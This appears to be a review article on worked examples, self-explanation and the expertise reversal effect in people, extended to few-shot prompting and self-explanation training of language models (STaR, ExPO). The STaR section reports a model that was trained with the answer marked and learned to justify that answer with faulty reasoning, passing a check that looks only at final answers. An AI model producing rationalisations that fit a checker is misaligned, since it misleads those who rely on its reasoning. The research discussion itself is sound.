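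People easily mistake a plausible mechanism for evidence. For example, a student might think that fitter astronauts perform better because physical tasks are easier for them, an explanation that makes sense whether or not the data support it. Giving that explanation also keeps the student's attention on the original theory, leaving less for results that contradict it. Siegler's five-year-olds had feedback on every answer, which may be why explaining their own answers did no harm, although it didn't help.

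Modrek and Lombrozo give an example of the problem from a study in which 127 children aged 10 to 12 examined records of astronauts' performance. One child believed that health affected performance. The child noticed that astronauts did badly whether the record listed their health as fair or excellent, which counted against this belief, but concluded, "I still think that it kind of makes a difference".

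Modrek and Lombrozo gave children one point for offering an explanation, another for referring to the data and a third for using the data accurately and consistently. The average score was only 1.08 out of 3. Children with higher scores did better on state mathematics and English tests the following year, even after accounting for their earlier test results. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the skill worth teaching is basing explanations on evidence.

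### A fluent explanation of a wrong answer

Suppose a teacher asks a child whether 2.43 or 2.897 is larger. The child leans slightly toward 2.43, and the teacher asks why before saying whether that is right. The child answers that 2.43 must be larger because 0.43 is in hundredths, 0.897 is in thousandths, and hundredths are bigger than thousandths. Siegler (2003) describes many children who reason this way.

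The child's statements about hundredths and thousandths are true, but they leave out how many of each there are. Forty-three hundredths make 430 thousandths, which is less than 897. The argument still sounds complete, so the child who began with a hunch now has a reason and feels sure.

The child next compares 2.8 with 2.357. The same rule gives 2.8, which the teacher confirms is correct. The child now has both an explanation and a correct answer that seems to support the rule, and will probably defend it more firmly when it fails.

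The opposite mistake is even more common among fourth and fifth graders, who often assume that the number with more digits after the decimal point is larger. That rule gives the right answer for 2.43 and 2.897 and the wrong one for 2.8 and 2.357. A teacher who marks only answers could confirm either misconception, depending on the question. These errors can last for years. In one study that Siegler cites, a third of seventh and ninth graders still made one or the other.

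If the teacher had first said that 2.897 is larger and asked why, the child's argument would have led to the wrong number, 2.43. The child would have had to look for what was missing from the argument, and could then have explained why 2.43 had seemed larger.

The growing confidence in this example is an assumption, and explaining can have the opposite effect. Modrek and Lombrozo cite studies in which explaining made adults and children better judges of their own understanding. Someone who gets stuck while trying to explain how a lock works discovers a gap in their understanding. The child with the decimals never gets stuck, so trying to explain gives the child no warning.

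### How many answers have to be right

Explaining an answer should help when the answer is known to be correct, but it can entrench an error when it isn't. In a mixture of right and wrong answers, let *p* be the share that are right, *a* the average gain from explaining a right one and *b* the average loss from explaining a wrong one without correction. The net benefit per answer is *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). More than half the answers must be right if the gain and loss are equal, and more than three-quarters if the loss is three times the gain.

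The experiments roughly fit this pattern. Explaining their own moves helped Gagné and Smith's students, who were usually right, and hurt Kuhn and Katz's, who were often wrong. But the tasks differed too much to estimate *a* and *b* from them, and the calculation leaves out the exceptions that cause learners to make mistakes even when *p* is 1.

Training AI models on explanations of verified answers should help more than training them on explanations of unverified ones, and the second kind of training should become harmful as the share of wrong answers rises. This prediction would fail if a model learned equally well from explanations of right and wrong answers. Siegler's experimenter could always supply the correct answer. A proof checker can sometimes take over that role for a model working beyond human skill, but in most subjects *p* would be unknown.

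## Trainees for whom worked examples stop helping

Someone who can already solve a type of problem may learn less from reading a correct solution than from solving another problem of that type. Psychologists have followed trainees from the stage where worked examples helped most to the stage where the trainees learned more without them.

Beginners learn well from worked examples. In a typical experiment, one group solves a series of practice problems, while another gets a similar series in which every other problem is already solved. Sweller and Cooper found in 1985 that this mixture worked better than problems alone. Trafton and Reiser found in 1993 that it also worked better than examples alone, according to Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006), in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*. Psychologists call the advantage over problem-solving the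 worked-example effect. The usual explanation is that beginners who must find a solution themselves try one thing after another until something works, and may not notice why it worked.

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies of students from elementary school to university. The average effect was *g* = 0.48, so a typical student who studied examples would outscore about 68% of the comparison students. Correct examples alone helped more than incorrect examples or a mixture of the two.

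The effect was smaller when researchers paired the examples with prompts for self-explanation. This was surprising because a year earlier, a poster by the same team, *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), had described such prompts as a way to get students to connect procedures with concepts. Bisra's meta-analysis compared explaining with not explaining, and found that prompts had a benefit of 0.36 for people studying worked examples. Barbieri's team instead compared examples with problem-solving, and tested whether the advantage of examples was larger in studies with prompts or in studies without them, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The studies with prompts may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as the difficulty of the material. Prompts also take time that students could spend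 on more examples.

Another possibility is that good examples already lead students to explain. Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, analyzed the work of 115 university students on six open-ended statistics problems. All had to justify their answers in writing, and about half had worked examples to study. The students with examples wrote better justifications, which seemed to account for part of what they learned, especially among those who knew less at the start. The same analysis of an earlier experiment found no such link, so the evidence is mixed, but either way the benefits of examples and of explaining aren't simply additive.

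### Apprentices learning about relay circuits

In 2001 Kalyuga, Chandler, Tuovinen and Sweller published two experiments with apprentices in mechanical trades. The apprentices learned to write programs for relay circuits, which use electrically operated switches, and equations describing how these circuits behave. For example, an equation might express that a lamp lights when switch A and at least one of switches B and C are closed.

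Some apprentices studied worked examples and others solved problems. They all then received the same intensive training, and the researchers compared the two methods again with the same people, on harder tasks of the same kind. The study took several weeks. Most studies of expertise reversal are shorter and compare beginners with different people who already know more.

The table gives results from both kinds of study, as reported in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007). Positive numbers mean that worked examples did better than the alternative.

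| Task | Alternative to worked examples | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same trainees, before and after training** | | | |
| Programs for relay circuits | Solving problems | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Equations for relay circuits | Solving problems | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Equations for relay circuits | Exploring | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| **Different learners** | | | |
| Using a database program | Exploring | 0.91 | −0.31 |
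| Coordinate geometry | Solving problems | 1.20 | −0.36 |

The first two rows are the experiments from the apprentice paper, and neither shows a complete reversal. In the first, worked examples lost most of their advantage but didn't become worse than problem-solving. In the second, the apprentices already knew the task somewhat, so the two methods began roughly equal and problem-solving then did better. The third row, from a companion paper, does show a reversal in the same people, who either studied examples or designed their own circuits on a screen and then wrote the equations for them.

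The experiments were small, with 24 trainees in each of the first two and 17 in the third. With 24 people in two equal groups, an effect size has a margin of error of roughly 0.8 in either direction, so no single number in those rows is strong evidence on its own. The fall from left to right in all five rows, by between 0.49 and 1.56, is more persuasive. If anything, the harder tasks after training make the result more convincing, because they should have made the apprentices need examples more.

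Comparisons between different people have another weakness. Students who know more about geometry may also be more able or more interested, and those traits could make examples less useful to them. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) describes an experiment that dealt with this by creating the difference in knowledge. The researchers randomly assigned 93 students to receive either a plain introduction to statistical data analysis or one with extra examples and illustrations. The students then used a computer program with or without explanations. The reversal appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it. This suggests that knowledge itself is part of the cause, although a better introduction hardly makes someone an expert.

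### Reading an argument or writing one

Leppink, Broers and colleagues (2011), in *Self-explanation in the domain of statistics*, found a similar pattern when they compared examples with an alternative closer to self-explanation. They gave 105 first-year university students an hour to study a text about how a statistic, such as an average, varies from sample to sample. In one task, students had to decide whether a random sample from a population with a mean of 10 must also have a mean of 10.

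One group answered questions about the relevant terms and then wrote an argument about whether the statement was true. A second group read a finished argument that the statement was false, because the sample mean equals 10 on average across possible samples but the mean of any particular sample can be different. A third group only answered the questions, and a fourth reread the text.

The researchers had split the students in half by their scores on an earlier test of statistical reasoning. In the lower half, students who read finished arguments scored 6.00 out of 10 on a test of understanding, while those who wrote their own scored 4.64 (*d* = 0.96). In the upper half, the readers scored 5.85 and the writers 6.79 (*d* = 0.51). With 13 or 14 students in each of these groups, the second difference could be due to chance, but the overall finding that the best method depended on prior knowledge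 was statistically significant at the 5% level. A separate test of definitions showed no reversal.

The less knowledgeable writers also scored slightly below students who had only reread the text. Leppink and colleagues suggest that people can't build a sound argument from flawed or incomplete knowledge. If so, the prediction that a model should learn more from its own explanations than from supplied ones holds only if the model knows enough to produce good explanations. A weaker model might do better with someone else's.

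### The average across 60 studies

In 2025 Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of 60 studies of expertise reversal, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, students with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of support than with a little (*d* = 0.505), while students with more prior knowledge learned less with a lot of support than with a little (*d* = −0.428).

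This is much stronger evidence than any of the small experiments, though "support" covers more than worked examples. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few studies included young children.

The negative figure is a comparison between two ways of teaching. Advanced students learned less with a lot of support than they would have with little, but that doesn't mean they knew less afterward than before. The apprentices' negative numbers are also comparisons. The apprentices might have learned something from every example, but less than they would have from problems.

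### Why a correct example can get in the way

Kalyuga's explanation starts with working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. A beginner studying a relay circuit has to consider every switch separately, and a worked example reduces the load by showing what to do next. An experienced trainee sees two switches side by side as a single unit and can write the whole equation in one go. When that trainee reads the example, they have to match each printed line to something they already know, which takes up working memory without teaching them anything.

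An earlier experiment by Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller fits this account well. New trainees learned more from wiring diagrams with written explanations than from diagrams alone, by 1.89 on a fault-finding test. After extensive training, they did better with the diagrams alone, by 0.88, and rated them easier to process. The explanations were still accurate, but the trainees no longer needed them.

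The direct evidence about mental load is weaker. Leppink's students rated their effort on a nine-point scale. The more knowledgeable students gave higher ratings for reading arguments (6.62) than for writing them (5.93), and the less knowledgeable students gave higher ratings for writing (6.21) than for reading (5.92), but this pattern could easily be due to chance. A single rating also can't separate useful effort from wasted effort. Leppink and colleagues interpret the effort of reading examples as productive for the beginners, who learned from it, and as more of a distraction for the advanced students, who learned less. That may be right, but it is hard to disprove because it classifies effort as good or bad only after the test scores are known.

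Another explanation is that reading an example takes the place of practice. Corral (2023) points out that solving a problem gives learners a chance to recall a method and apply it, while an example supplies the method and shows it applied. Recalling something tends to strengthen the memory of it. A complete beginner has no method to recall, which could be why the loss only shows up later.

Reisslein's experiment gives this idea some support. The researchers taught 185 engineering students to analyze electrical circuits on a computer. One group studied a worked example and then solved a similar problem, while another solved the problem first. By Kalyuga's figures, the less knowledgeable students learned more with the example first (0.33), and the more knowledgeable ones learned more with the problem first (0.37). Both groups had the same amount of material to read, so redundancy alone doesn't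 easily explain the difference. The advanced students seem to have benefited from trying a problem before seeing a solution. But a student who has just solved a problem can skim a similar solution, so the order may also have reduced the mental load.

Learning and the Brain also says that close guidance can affect motivation, making a beginner feel competent but an advanced student feel bored and controlled. This effect is plausible for a trainee being taught something familiar, but it has no obvious counterpart in supervised fine-tuning.

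The explanation most relevant to language models may be one that Kalyuga takes from the psychologist Richard Mayer, who noted that what learners already know can conflict with what they are taught. Suppose a student who multiplies 17 by 24 by computing 17 × 25 and subtracting 17 has to study a solution that splits 24 into 20 and 4. The student has to work out how the two methods relate or give up one that was working, which a beginner with no method of their own doesn't have to do.

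### Removing the solved steps

Teachers don't have to choose between a full solution and none. They can remove the solved steps one at a time, which is called fading. Reisslein's third group learned this way. One of the circuit problems in the experiment involves an aquarium pump with a resistance of 20 ohms and a light with a resistance of 40 ohms, connected in parallel to a 5-volt battery. The task is to find the total resistance, in three steps:

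1. Find the current through each device. The pump draws 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 amps and the light 5 ÷ 40 = 0.125 amps.
2. Add the currents to get 0.375 amps.
3. Divide the voltage by the total current to get about 13.3 ohms.

With backward fading, the first problem of this type comes with all three steps solved. The second leaves out the last step, so the student does only the final division. The third leaves out the last two steps, and the student solves the entire fourth problem.

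In several earlier experiments on probability and statistics, students learned more with backward fading. In the circuit experiment, none of the three methods did best overall. The less knowledgeable students learned more from complete examples followed by problems than from fading (0.28), while the more knowledgeable ones learned more from fading (0.26). The schedule probably contributed to this result, because steps disappeared at the same point for every student, whether or not they were ready. A related 2005 study by Jana Reisslein compared slower and faster moves from examples to problems. The slower pace was better by 1.30 for students with less knowledge and worse by 0.47 for students with more.

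Fading should follow the learner's progress. Kalyuga notes that people skilled at a task can often jump straight to a late stage of the solution. A teacher could show the start of a problem, ask for the next step, and remove more of the solution for students who skip ahead correctly.

Fading removes the help students get before they attempt a step, but they can still get corrections afterwards. In Reisslein's experiment, students had one try at each missing step, and then the computer displayed the right answer. Even the students who solved whole problems saw the correct solution in the end.

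### Advanced learners and learners beyond their teachers

The "experts" in this research are experts only in a limited sense. Kalyuga uses the word for people who can perform one narrow type of task fluently, and says that even preschool children could be experts at something like paper-folding. The apprentices had a few weeks of training. Leppink's advanced students were the upper half of a group that had never taken a university statistics course. Whoever wrote the materials knew far more than any of these learners and could have marked all their work.

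The examples were also correct. They became less useful because the learners no longer needed them, or needed practice more. None of these experiments had a learner who was better than the teacher, so they don't show what happens when an advanced learner studies a solution that is wrong, or one that is right but worse than the learner's own would have been.

Imitating a less skilled teacher can cause a different kind of harm. If a learner who solves 90% of problems correctly is trained to imitate a teacher who solves 80%, and the imitation succeeds, the learner will pick up some of the teacher's mistakes and may get worse. This couldn't have happened to the apprentices, but it could happen to a model that has surpassed the people who write its demonstrations, in addition to any harm from redundancy.

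Problem-solving, the alternative to examples, also works less well when nobody knows the answer. It helped Reisslein's advanced students, but the computer always had the answer. Without one, a learner who practices alone might repeat the same mistake, and a flawed example could still be better than nothing. The experiments support replacing demonstrations with practice only where someone or something can check the results, as Lean can for a formal proof.

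Skill in one area also doesn't make examples useless in another. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* cites studies in which both beginners and advanced learners benefited from worked examples about legal and clinical cases, perhaps because these less structured skills take longer to acquire. Even within a subject, the value of extra help can depend on the difficulty of the task. Lee and colleagues taught middle-school students about gases with a simulation that showed temperature and pressure either as words and numbers or with added pictures, such as burners and weights. When students worked with two quantities at a time, the pictures helped those who knew less science and hindered those who knew more. When they worked with three, the pictures helped everyone. A model that no longer needs demonstrations of school algebra might therefore still need them for harder mathematics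 or for legal reasoning.

### A prediction about demonstrations

If AI models resemble these learners, demonstrations should help a model less as its skill at a task rises, and may start to hinder its learning before it becomes more skilled than its teachers.

The first half of this prediction is more likely to hold. Tokens to which a model already assigns high probability add little to its loss, so training on a demonstration that closely matches what the model would have written should have almost no value and do little damage beyond wasting computing time.

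The value of worked examples turns negative only if something else goes wrong. The human solution might be correct but improbable under the model's policy, so that training on it pulls the model away from a method that already works, like a student who has to give up one way of multiplying for another. Or the demonstrations might take up training that the model could have used for its own attempts, with a checker to reward the correct ones. The model could then still improve, but by less than it would have with practice. The classroom experiments measured only this second kind of harm.

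A fair test would use only demonstrations known to be correct, and several models of different skill, all worse at the task than the people writing the demonstrations. One copy of each model would train on the demonstrations, a second would practice with a checker using the same amount of compute, and a third would stay untrained for comparison. The weakest models should gain more from demonstrations, since in practice they would rarely produce a correct attempt to reward, and the strongest should gain more from practice. If a strong model trained on demonstrations did worse than its untrained copy, that would be a more serious harm than expertise reversal in people, and the teacher's mistakes couldn't be the cause.

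## Language models given worked examples in the prompt

Putting worked examples in a model's prompt is a simpler experiment than training several copies of the model. The prompt might begin by asking how many trees workers planted in a grove that had 15 trees and now has 21. The solution subtracts 15 from 21 and ends, "So the answer is 6." A few more solved problems follow, and then the question the model has to answer. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call prompting without examples zero-shot prompting.

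The examples affect the model's output because the probability of each new token depends on all the text before it. After several solutions that end with "So the answer is", that phrase becomes a likely ending for the next one, and a method used in an example may become more likely in the same way. The examples don't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so their effect lasts only while they are in the prompt. The model is therefore more like a student in an open-book exam than like Kalyuga's apprentices, who studied their examples before the test.

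### A scoring error that favored examples

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether examples still help models with mathematics. They used Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Ministral models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and gave them problems from two tests. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school word problems that typically take three or four simple steps, and MATH has 5,000 high-school competition problems. Every prompt, with or without examples, included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

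On GSM8K, widely used scoring software ignored the boxed answer and took the last number in the response. In one case, a model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the software picked up a 12 and marked the response wrong. Models given examples ended with the answer more often, so the software made fewer mistakes with them. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the zero-shot scores, those scores were higher than all the few-shot scores. They left the few-shot scores uncorrected in that first comparison, but used the corrected method for all scores in later ones.

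They also blanked out parts of the examples while keeping the faulty scoring. Accuracy fell when they replaced the questions with "xxx", and fell further when they replaced the solutions too. When they also removed "So the answer is", the examples no longer helped, so the examples had mostly been showing the models how to end their answers.

With the scoring fixed, Cheng and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing eight examples, from random selection to methods that favor similar problems or longer solutions. For the stronger models, few-shot accuracy was usually about the same as zero-shot accuracy or lower. The exceptions on GSM8K were tiny, around 0.2 percentage points in some cases. They ran each condition only once, so differences this small are weak evidence. On MATH, nearly every set of examples led to lower accuracy than giving no examples.

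Examples did clearly raise the accuracy of three weaker models, the small Llama 3.2-1B and the older Llama 2-7B and Qwen-7B. But Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is newer than Qwen-7B and has about a fifth as many parameters, did best without examples. So the benefit seems to depend more on what a model can already do than on its size. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models were trained on so many step-by-step solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing.

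### Better examples and scrambled ones

The standard examples might have been too easy for strong models. To check this, Cheng and colleagues gave three Qwen2.5 models examples written by the more capable Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. These generally worked better than the standard ones, and six examples from Qwen2.5-Max raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score on MATH slightly above its zero-shot score. In most other cases, the models still did as well or better with no examples.

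Cheng and colleagues then damaged the examples by replacing half the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most cases accuracy barely changed. The largest model did as well with half the tokens replaced as with intact examples, and sometimes slightly better. They concluded that strong models mostly ignore the examples and follow the instruction.

They support this with attention maps, which show how much each new token draws on each earlier one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the examples received little attention. This is weaker evidence than the scrambling, because attention doesn't reliably show what affects an answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, found no correlation across models between the share of attention that examples received and how much they helped.

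One of Cheng's results also suggests that "ignore" is too strong. Llama 3.1-8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples and 182 with eight of them, but only 91 problems were in both sets. With the examples, the model corrected 92 of its wrong answers and got 91 other problems wrong that it had solved without them. Some of these problems may have been so borderline that any change to the prompt would have changed the result, but the examples clearly affected the output.

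### Whether this is expertise reversal

Cheng and colleagues compare the models with human learners, and the effect runs in the same direction in both. Weaker models do better with examples, while stronger ones do no better or slightly worse.

The cause looks different, however. If the content of the examples burdened a strong model, as Kalyuga thinks it burdens advanced learners, blanking it out should have raised accuracy, but accuracy mostly stayed the same. The benefit may also shrink because a model that already solves nearly every problem has little room to improve.

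A true crossover would require the same correct examples to make weak models more accurate and strong models less accurate on the same problems, by more than chance would explain. The scoring would have to count correct answers in any format. Strong models would also have to stay as accurate when given filler text of the same length, since otherwise the longer prompt could be causing the loss.

Ovcharov used this kind of filler with 12 open models, but on classifying news and court cases rather than on reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that lost accuracy on both tasks when given examples. It lost 2.5 and 1.0 points, which could easily be chance with about 200 items per task. Random text of the same length accounted for 79% of the change that the examples made to its internal state, so it seems to have used little of their content. When Ovcharov blocked its attention to the examples,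 it classified about seven more of the 204 news items correctly, so the examples may also have done some harm. Skill can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3 32B started at almost the same accuracy on the news items, about 58%, and gained nearly 15 points from the examples.

### Tests on reasoning models

Reasoning models, often trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, write a long chain of thought before answering. Some of them lose much more accuracy from examples than Cheng's models did. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. For each problem, they retrieved the most similar problems from a large collection and showed them to the model with DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Accuracy fell for every model, by roughly 6–16% with one example and by up to 35% with three.

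A mismatch in style probably didn't cause the drop, because two of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and still lost accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that models copied steps that didn't fit the new problem. One problem asked for seatings in which two people could sit together but not three in a row. The example was about forbidden pairs, and the model applied that rule to the chairs, ruling out seatings that the problem allowed. The models behaved more like the weaker physics students, who reread examples looking for something to copy, than like an expert slowed down by redundant help.

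The remedy also resembled self-explanation. The model first compared the example with the new problem and wrote down which strategies should carry over. It then solved the problem without seeing the example. A 7-billion-parameter model that scored 42% with no example reached 48% this way, and GPT-4.1 went from 34% to 48%. Part of the gain came from the extra computation. When the smaller model instead made three attempts and gave its most common answer, it scored 46.7%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 48% is slight.

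Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, had reported nearly the opposite a few months earlier. On AIME 2024, a single example raised a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 10% to 56.7%. The low baseline makes this gain hard to interpret. With a bare prompt and no random sampling, the model produced an average of 414 remarks such as "Wait" per problem, and the examples nearly eliminated them. Without examples, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 6.7% in this setup, compared with 42% on AIME 2025 in Wang's. Ge's examples probably helped models that were stuck in loops, which is useful but provides little evidence about whether a model that is working normally needs them.

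Tests from 2026 include newer models. In one, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, 2026) gave eight solved logic problems to models of widely varying skill. The table shows accuracy without examples and how many percentage points it changed with them.

| Model | Medium problems, no examples | Change with examples | Hard problems, no examples | Change with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
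| Llama 3.1-8B | 57.3% | +15.6 | 53.0% | +4.8 |
| Gemma 4-4B | 65.5% | +19.7 | 61.5% | +8.7 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 74.3% | +12.9 | 58.3% | +16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.0% | +4.8 | 59.3% | +15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.0% | +5.3 | 56.5% | +18.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | +3.1 | 73.3% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.0% | +3.1 | 82.0% | +5.1 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 90.2% | +1.3 | 87.3% | −1.4 |

On the medium problems, the benefit shrinks as models improve but never turns negative. On the hard ones, two of the three strongest models lose a little and the third gains 5 points. The weakest model gains less on hard problems than on medium ones, perhaps because it can't follow the longer arguments well enough to use them. Qwen2.5-72B, which gained almost nothing from examples in Cheng's mathematics tests, gains 16 points on the hard logic problems.

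*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that looks most like a crossover. Three recent models were tested on 500 problems from MATH, with no examples and then with three successful solutions to other problems, apparently from the model's own earlier attempts. The weakest model, Gemma 4 E4B, improved from 67.7% to 77.9%. Qwen3-8B fell from 83.2% to 79.8%, and the strongest, Ministral 3 8B, fell from 87.5% to 68.1%.

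However, Gemma often failed to put its answer in the required box, so its improvement may be another case of Cheng's formatting effect. The three models also come from different families, so the effect of skill can't be separated from that of other differences between them. The pattern doesn't hold across Zhang's other tasks, and on one test of following instructions, examples made all three models worse.

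Ministral's loss is much too large to be chance, and its cause may be the kind of copying that Wang described. When Zhang and colleagues gave it examples chosen for their similarity to the question, it scored 26.5%, although that set also left out problems the model always solved. When they gave it short lessons drawn from its attempts, it scored about 88%. Zhang and colleagues think the shorter prompt may explain the higher score. Evidence from models that also process images points more toward copying. In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), the first example alone caused 86–100% of the drop in accuracy in several models, well before the prompt became long.

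There is good evidence that worked examples help less as models improve, and that they sometimes make strong models perform noticeably worse. But none of these experiments has shown that the same examples help weak models and harm strong ones for reasons other than formatting and prompt length.

### Examples that a model explains for itself

When few-shot prompting was still standard practice, Zhao, Yao and colleagues asked in *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (2023) whether people write the best examples for prompts. Citing Chi's study of physics students, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 questions with answers and had it explain each answer. They discarded explanations that didn't lead the model back to the given answer and put five of the rest in the prompt for new questions.

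GPT-3.5 scored 57.5% on a set of medical exam questions when the examples in its prompt included its own explanations, and 55.6% when they included explanations written by people. On a second medical test, the two kinds of explanation led to equal scores. On yes-or-no questions that required general knowledge, the model scored 58.5% with its own explanations and 56.1% with those written by people. Without any examples, it scored 45.6% on the yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing, so the scoring may have missed some correct answers here as well.

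In a version that used more varied explanations, those of wrong answers worked almost as well as those of right ones, scoring 59.4% on the first medical test compared with 59.6%. Siegler's children, by contrast, learned more when they explained correct answers. GPT-3.5 presumably already had the medical knowledge and took little from the examples except a way of writing, so checking them hardly mattered. Checking matters much more when the model can learn the rule only from the examples. In such tasks, *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a single corrupted example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points, in large models as well as small ones.

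Zhao and colleagues also had five models use each other's explanations, and four did best with their own. Llama 2-7B scored 30.6% with its own explanations and 18.1% with those of GPT-3.5, a much stronger model. A model's own explanations seem to help because their style of reasoning and writing is familiar to it, or in-distribution, rather than because it produced them. When the researchers trained the smaller Mistral-7B to imitate GPT-3.5's explanations, GPT-3.5 did around 4% better with the imitations than with its own.

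Later results make the 2023 advantage over human-written examples look less important, at least in mathematics. That advantage means little if a model does as well with no examples, and Ministral lost 19 points when given successful solutions that were probably its own. Zhao's questions tested medical and general knowledge, where examples may still help. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with current models and a scorer that accepts correct answers in any format.

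## Training a model on its own explanation of a known answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model nothing about a problem when all its attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *K* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᴷ. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates this chance for groups of 16 attempts. At a success rate of 30%, all 16 fail in about one group in 300. At 10%, all 16 fail in nearly one group in five. By the same formula, at 0.1%, all 16 would fail in more than 98% of groups.

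Some versions of the method also penalize a model for moving away from its starting policy. *ExTra* (2026) shows that in a failed group, only this penalty affects training, so the model may even drift back toward that policy.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied such a stall with a simple puzzle. Ten paths of ten points each lead out from a center, and the model has to find the one that ends at a given point. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never solved it, and none of four reinforcement learning methods raised its success rate above zero. One of these methods rewards a step if attempts that continue from it succeed more often, but that can't help when no attempts succeed.

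Learning started once the researchers mixed in easier puzzles with five paths of five points. Puzzles with only two paths didn't help, because the model learned to check two paths and then answer. Easier problems can therefore help a stalled model learn, but someone has to find ones that teach the right skill. Another option is to tell the model the answer and have it explain why the answer is right.

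### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced this method. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is very weak by current standards, and repeated four steps:

1. The model tries every problem, with a few worked examples in its prompt.
2. It tries each problem it got wrong again, this time with the correct answer marked in the prompt.
3. The researchers discard all reasoning that doesn't end in the correct answer.
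4. They train a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and use that copy for the next round.

In the second step, a model writes answer-conditioned explanations, which are reasoning written after it has been given the correct answer. The researchers remove the marked answer from the prompt before training on these explanations, so the model learns to produce the reasoning from the question alone, which is all it will have in a test.

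The explanations helped most in arithmetic. After one round, accuracy on adding two-digit numbers rose from under 1% to 32%. Without explanations, the model generally had to master shorter numbers before it made progress on longer ones. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it scored 72.5% with explanations and 68.8% without. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, it scored 10.7% with explanations and 10.1% without. Explanations added only 0.5% of the GSM8K problems to the training data, perhaps because GPT-J could rarely work out a solution even when given the answer.

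Checking only the final answer lets bad reasoning through. One question was where a man might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the marked answer was "train station". The model wrote that people wait for flights at airports, and concluded from this that the answer was the train station. This version of the model had been trained on some prompts that still had the answer marked, so it had learned that the marked answer was always right.

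Zelikman and colleagues warn that guessing makes this problem worse. A model that guesses is right about 20% of the time on questions with five options and half the time on yes-or-no questions, however bad its reasoning. Some bad reasoning may be tolerable, though. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes a related method that sometimes produced correct answers for the wrong reasons, but the models improved on most tasks.

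### Two conditions for a useful training text

STaR showed that training on these explanations can work. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, tried to explain why, and why the explanations might work better than solutions written by experts. (The name is short for Self-Explanation Policy Optimization.)

Their argument starts from the model's success rate on a question *q* with the correct answer *a*. The model writes some reasoning *c* with probability π(*c* | *q*), and then gives the right answer with probability π(*a* | *q*, *c*). Adding up over every possible piece of reasoning gives the success rate:

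*J* = Σ π(*c* | *q*) × π(*a* | *q*, *c*)

Training moves probability from some texts to others. *J* rises if the texts that gain probability are more likely to lead to the right answer than the texts that lose it. So one condition for a useful training text is that it makes the right answer more probable than the model's own attempts do. Two pieces of reasoning can therefore be ranked by how probable they make the right answer, even when both ended in a wrong one.

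The other condition is that the text is in-distribution, meaning reasonably probable under the current policy. A small training step multiplies a text's probability by some factor. Making a text 10% more probable matters if the model sometimes writes it, but makes almost no difference if the model practically never does.

The table compares three texts using invented numbers. The assumptions are that the model's typical attempts lead to the right answer 2% of the time, and that any probability a text gains comes from those attempts.

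| Training text | Probability under the policy | Chance of the right answer after it | Relative gain in *J* if the text becomes 10% more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's solution | 1 in 1 billion | 95% | 1 |
| Model's own attempt | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0 |
| Model's explanation of the answer | 1 in 100,000 | 60% | about 6,200 |

The explanation is less probable than the model's own attempt and less reliable than the expert's solution, but it is the only one of the three that is both reasonably probable and reasonably reliable.

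This argument leaves out the main reason training is useful, which is that learning one text also changes the probability of many similar ones. No single text in the table is probable enough to matter much by itself. Zhou and colleagues expect the omitted effect to be small unless the questions and reasoning are very alike, but their supporting lemma shows only the direction in which the effect changes, not that it is small. Their calculation also covers a single small step, whereas a long run of supervised fine-tuning can make an improbable solution probable.

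Their measurements support the ranking. Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, gave its own explanations a much higher probability than it gave expert solutions. GPT-4o, the judge, usually found more correct steps in the explanations than in the model's unaided attempts.

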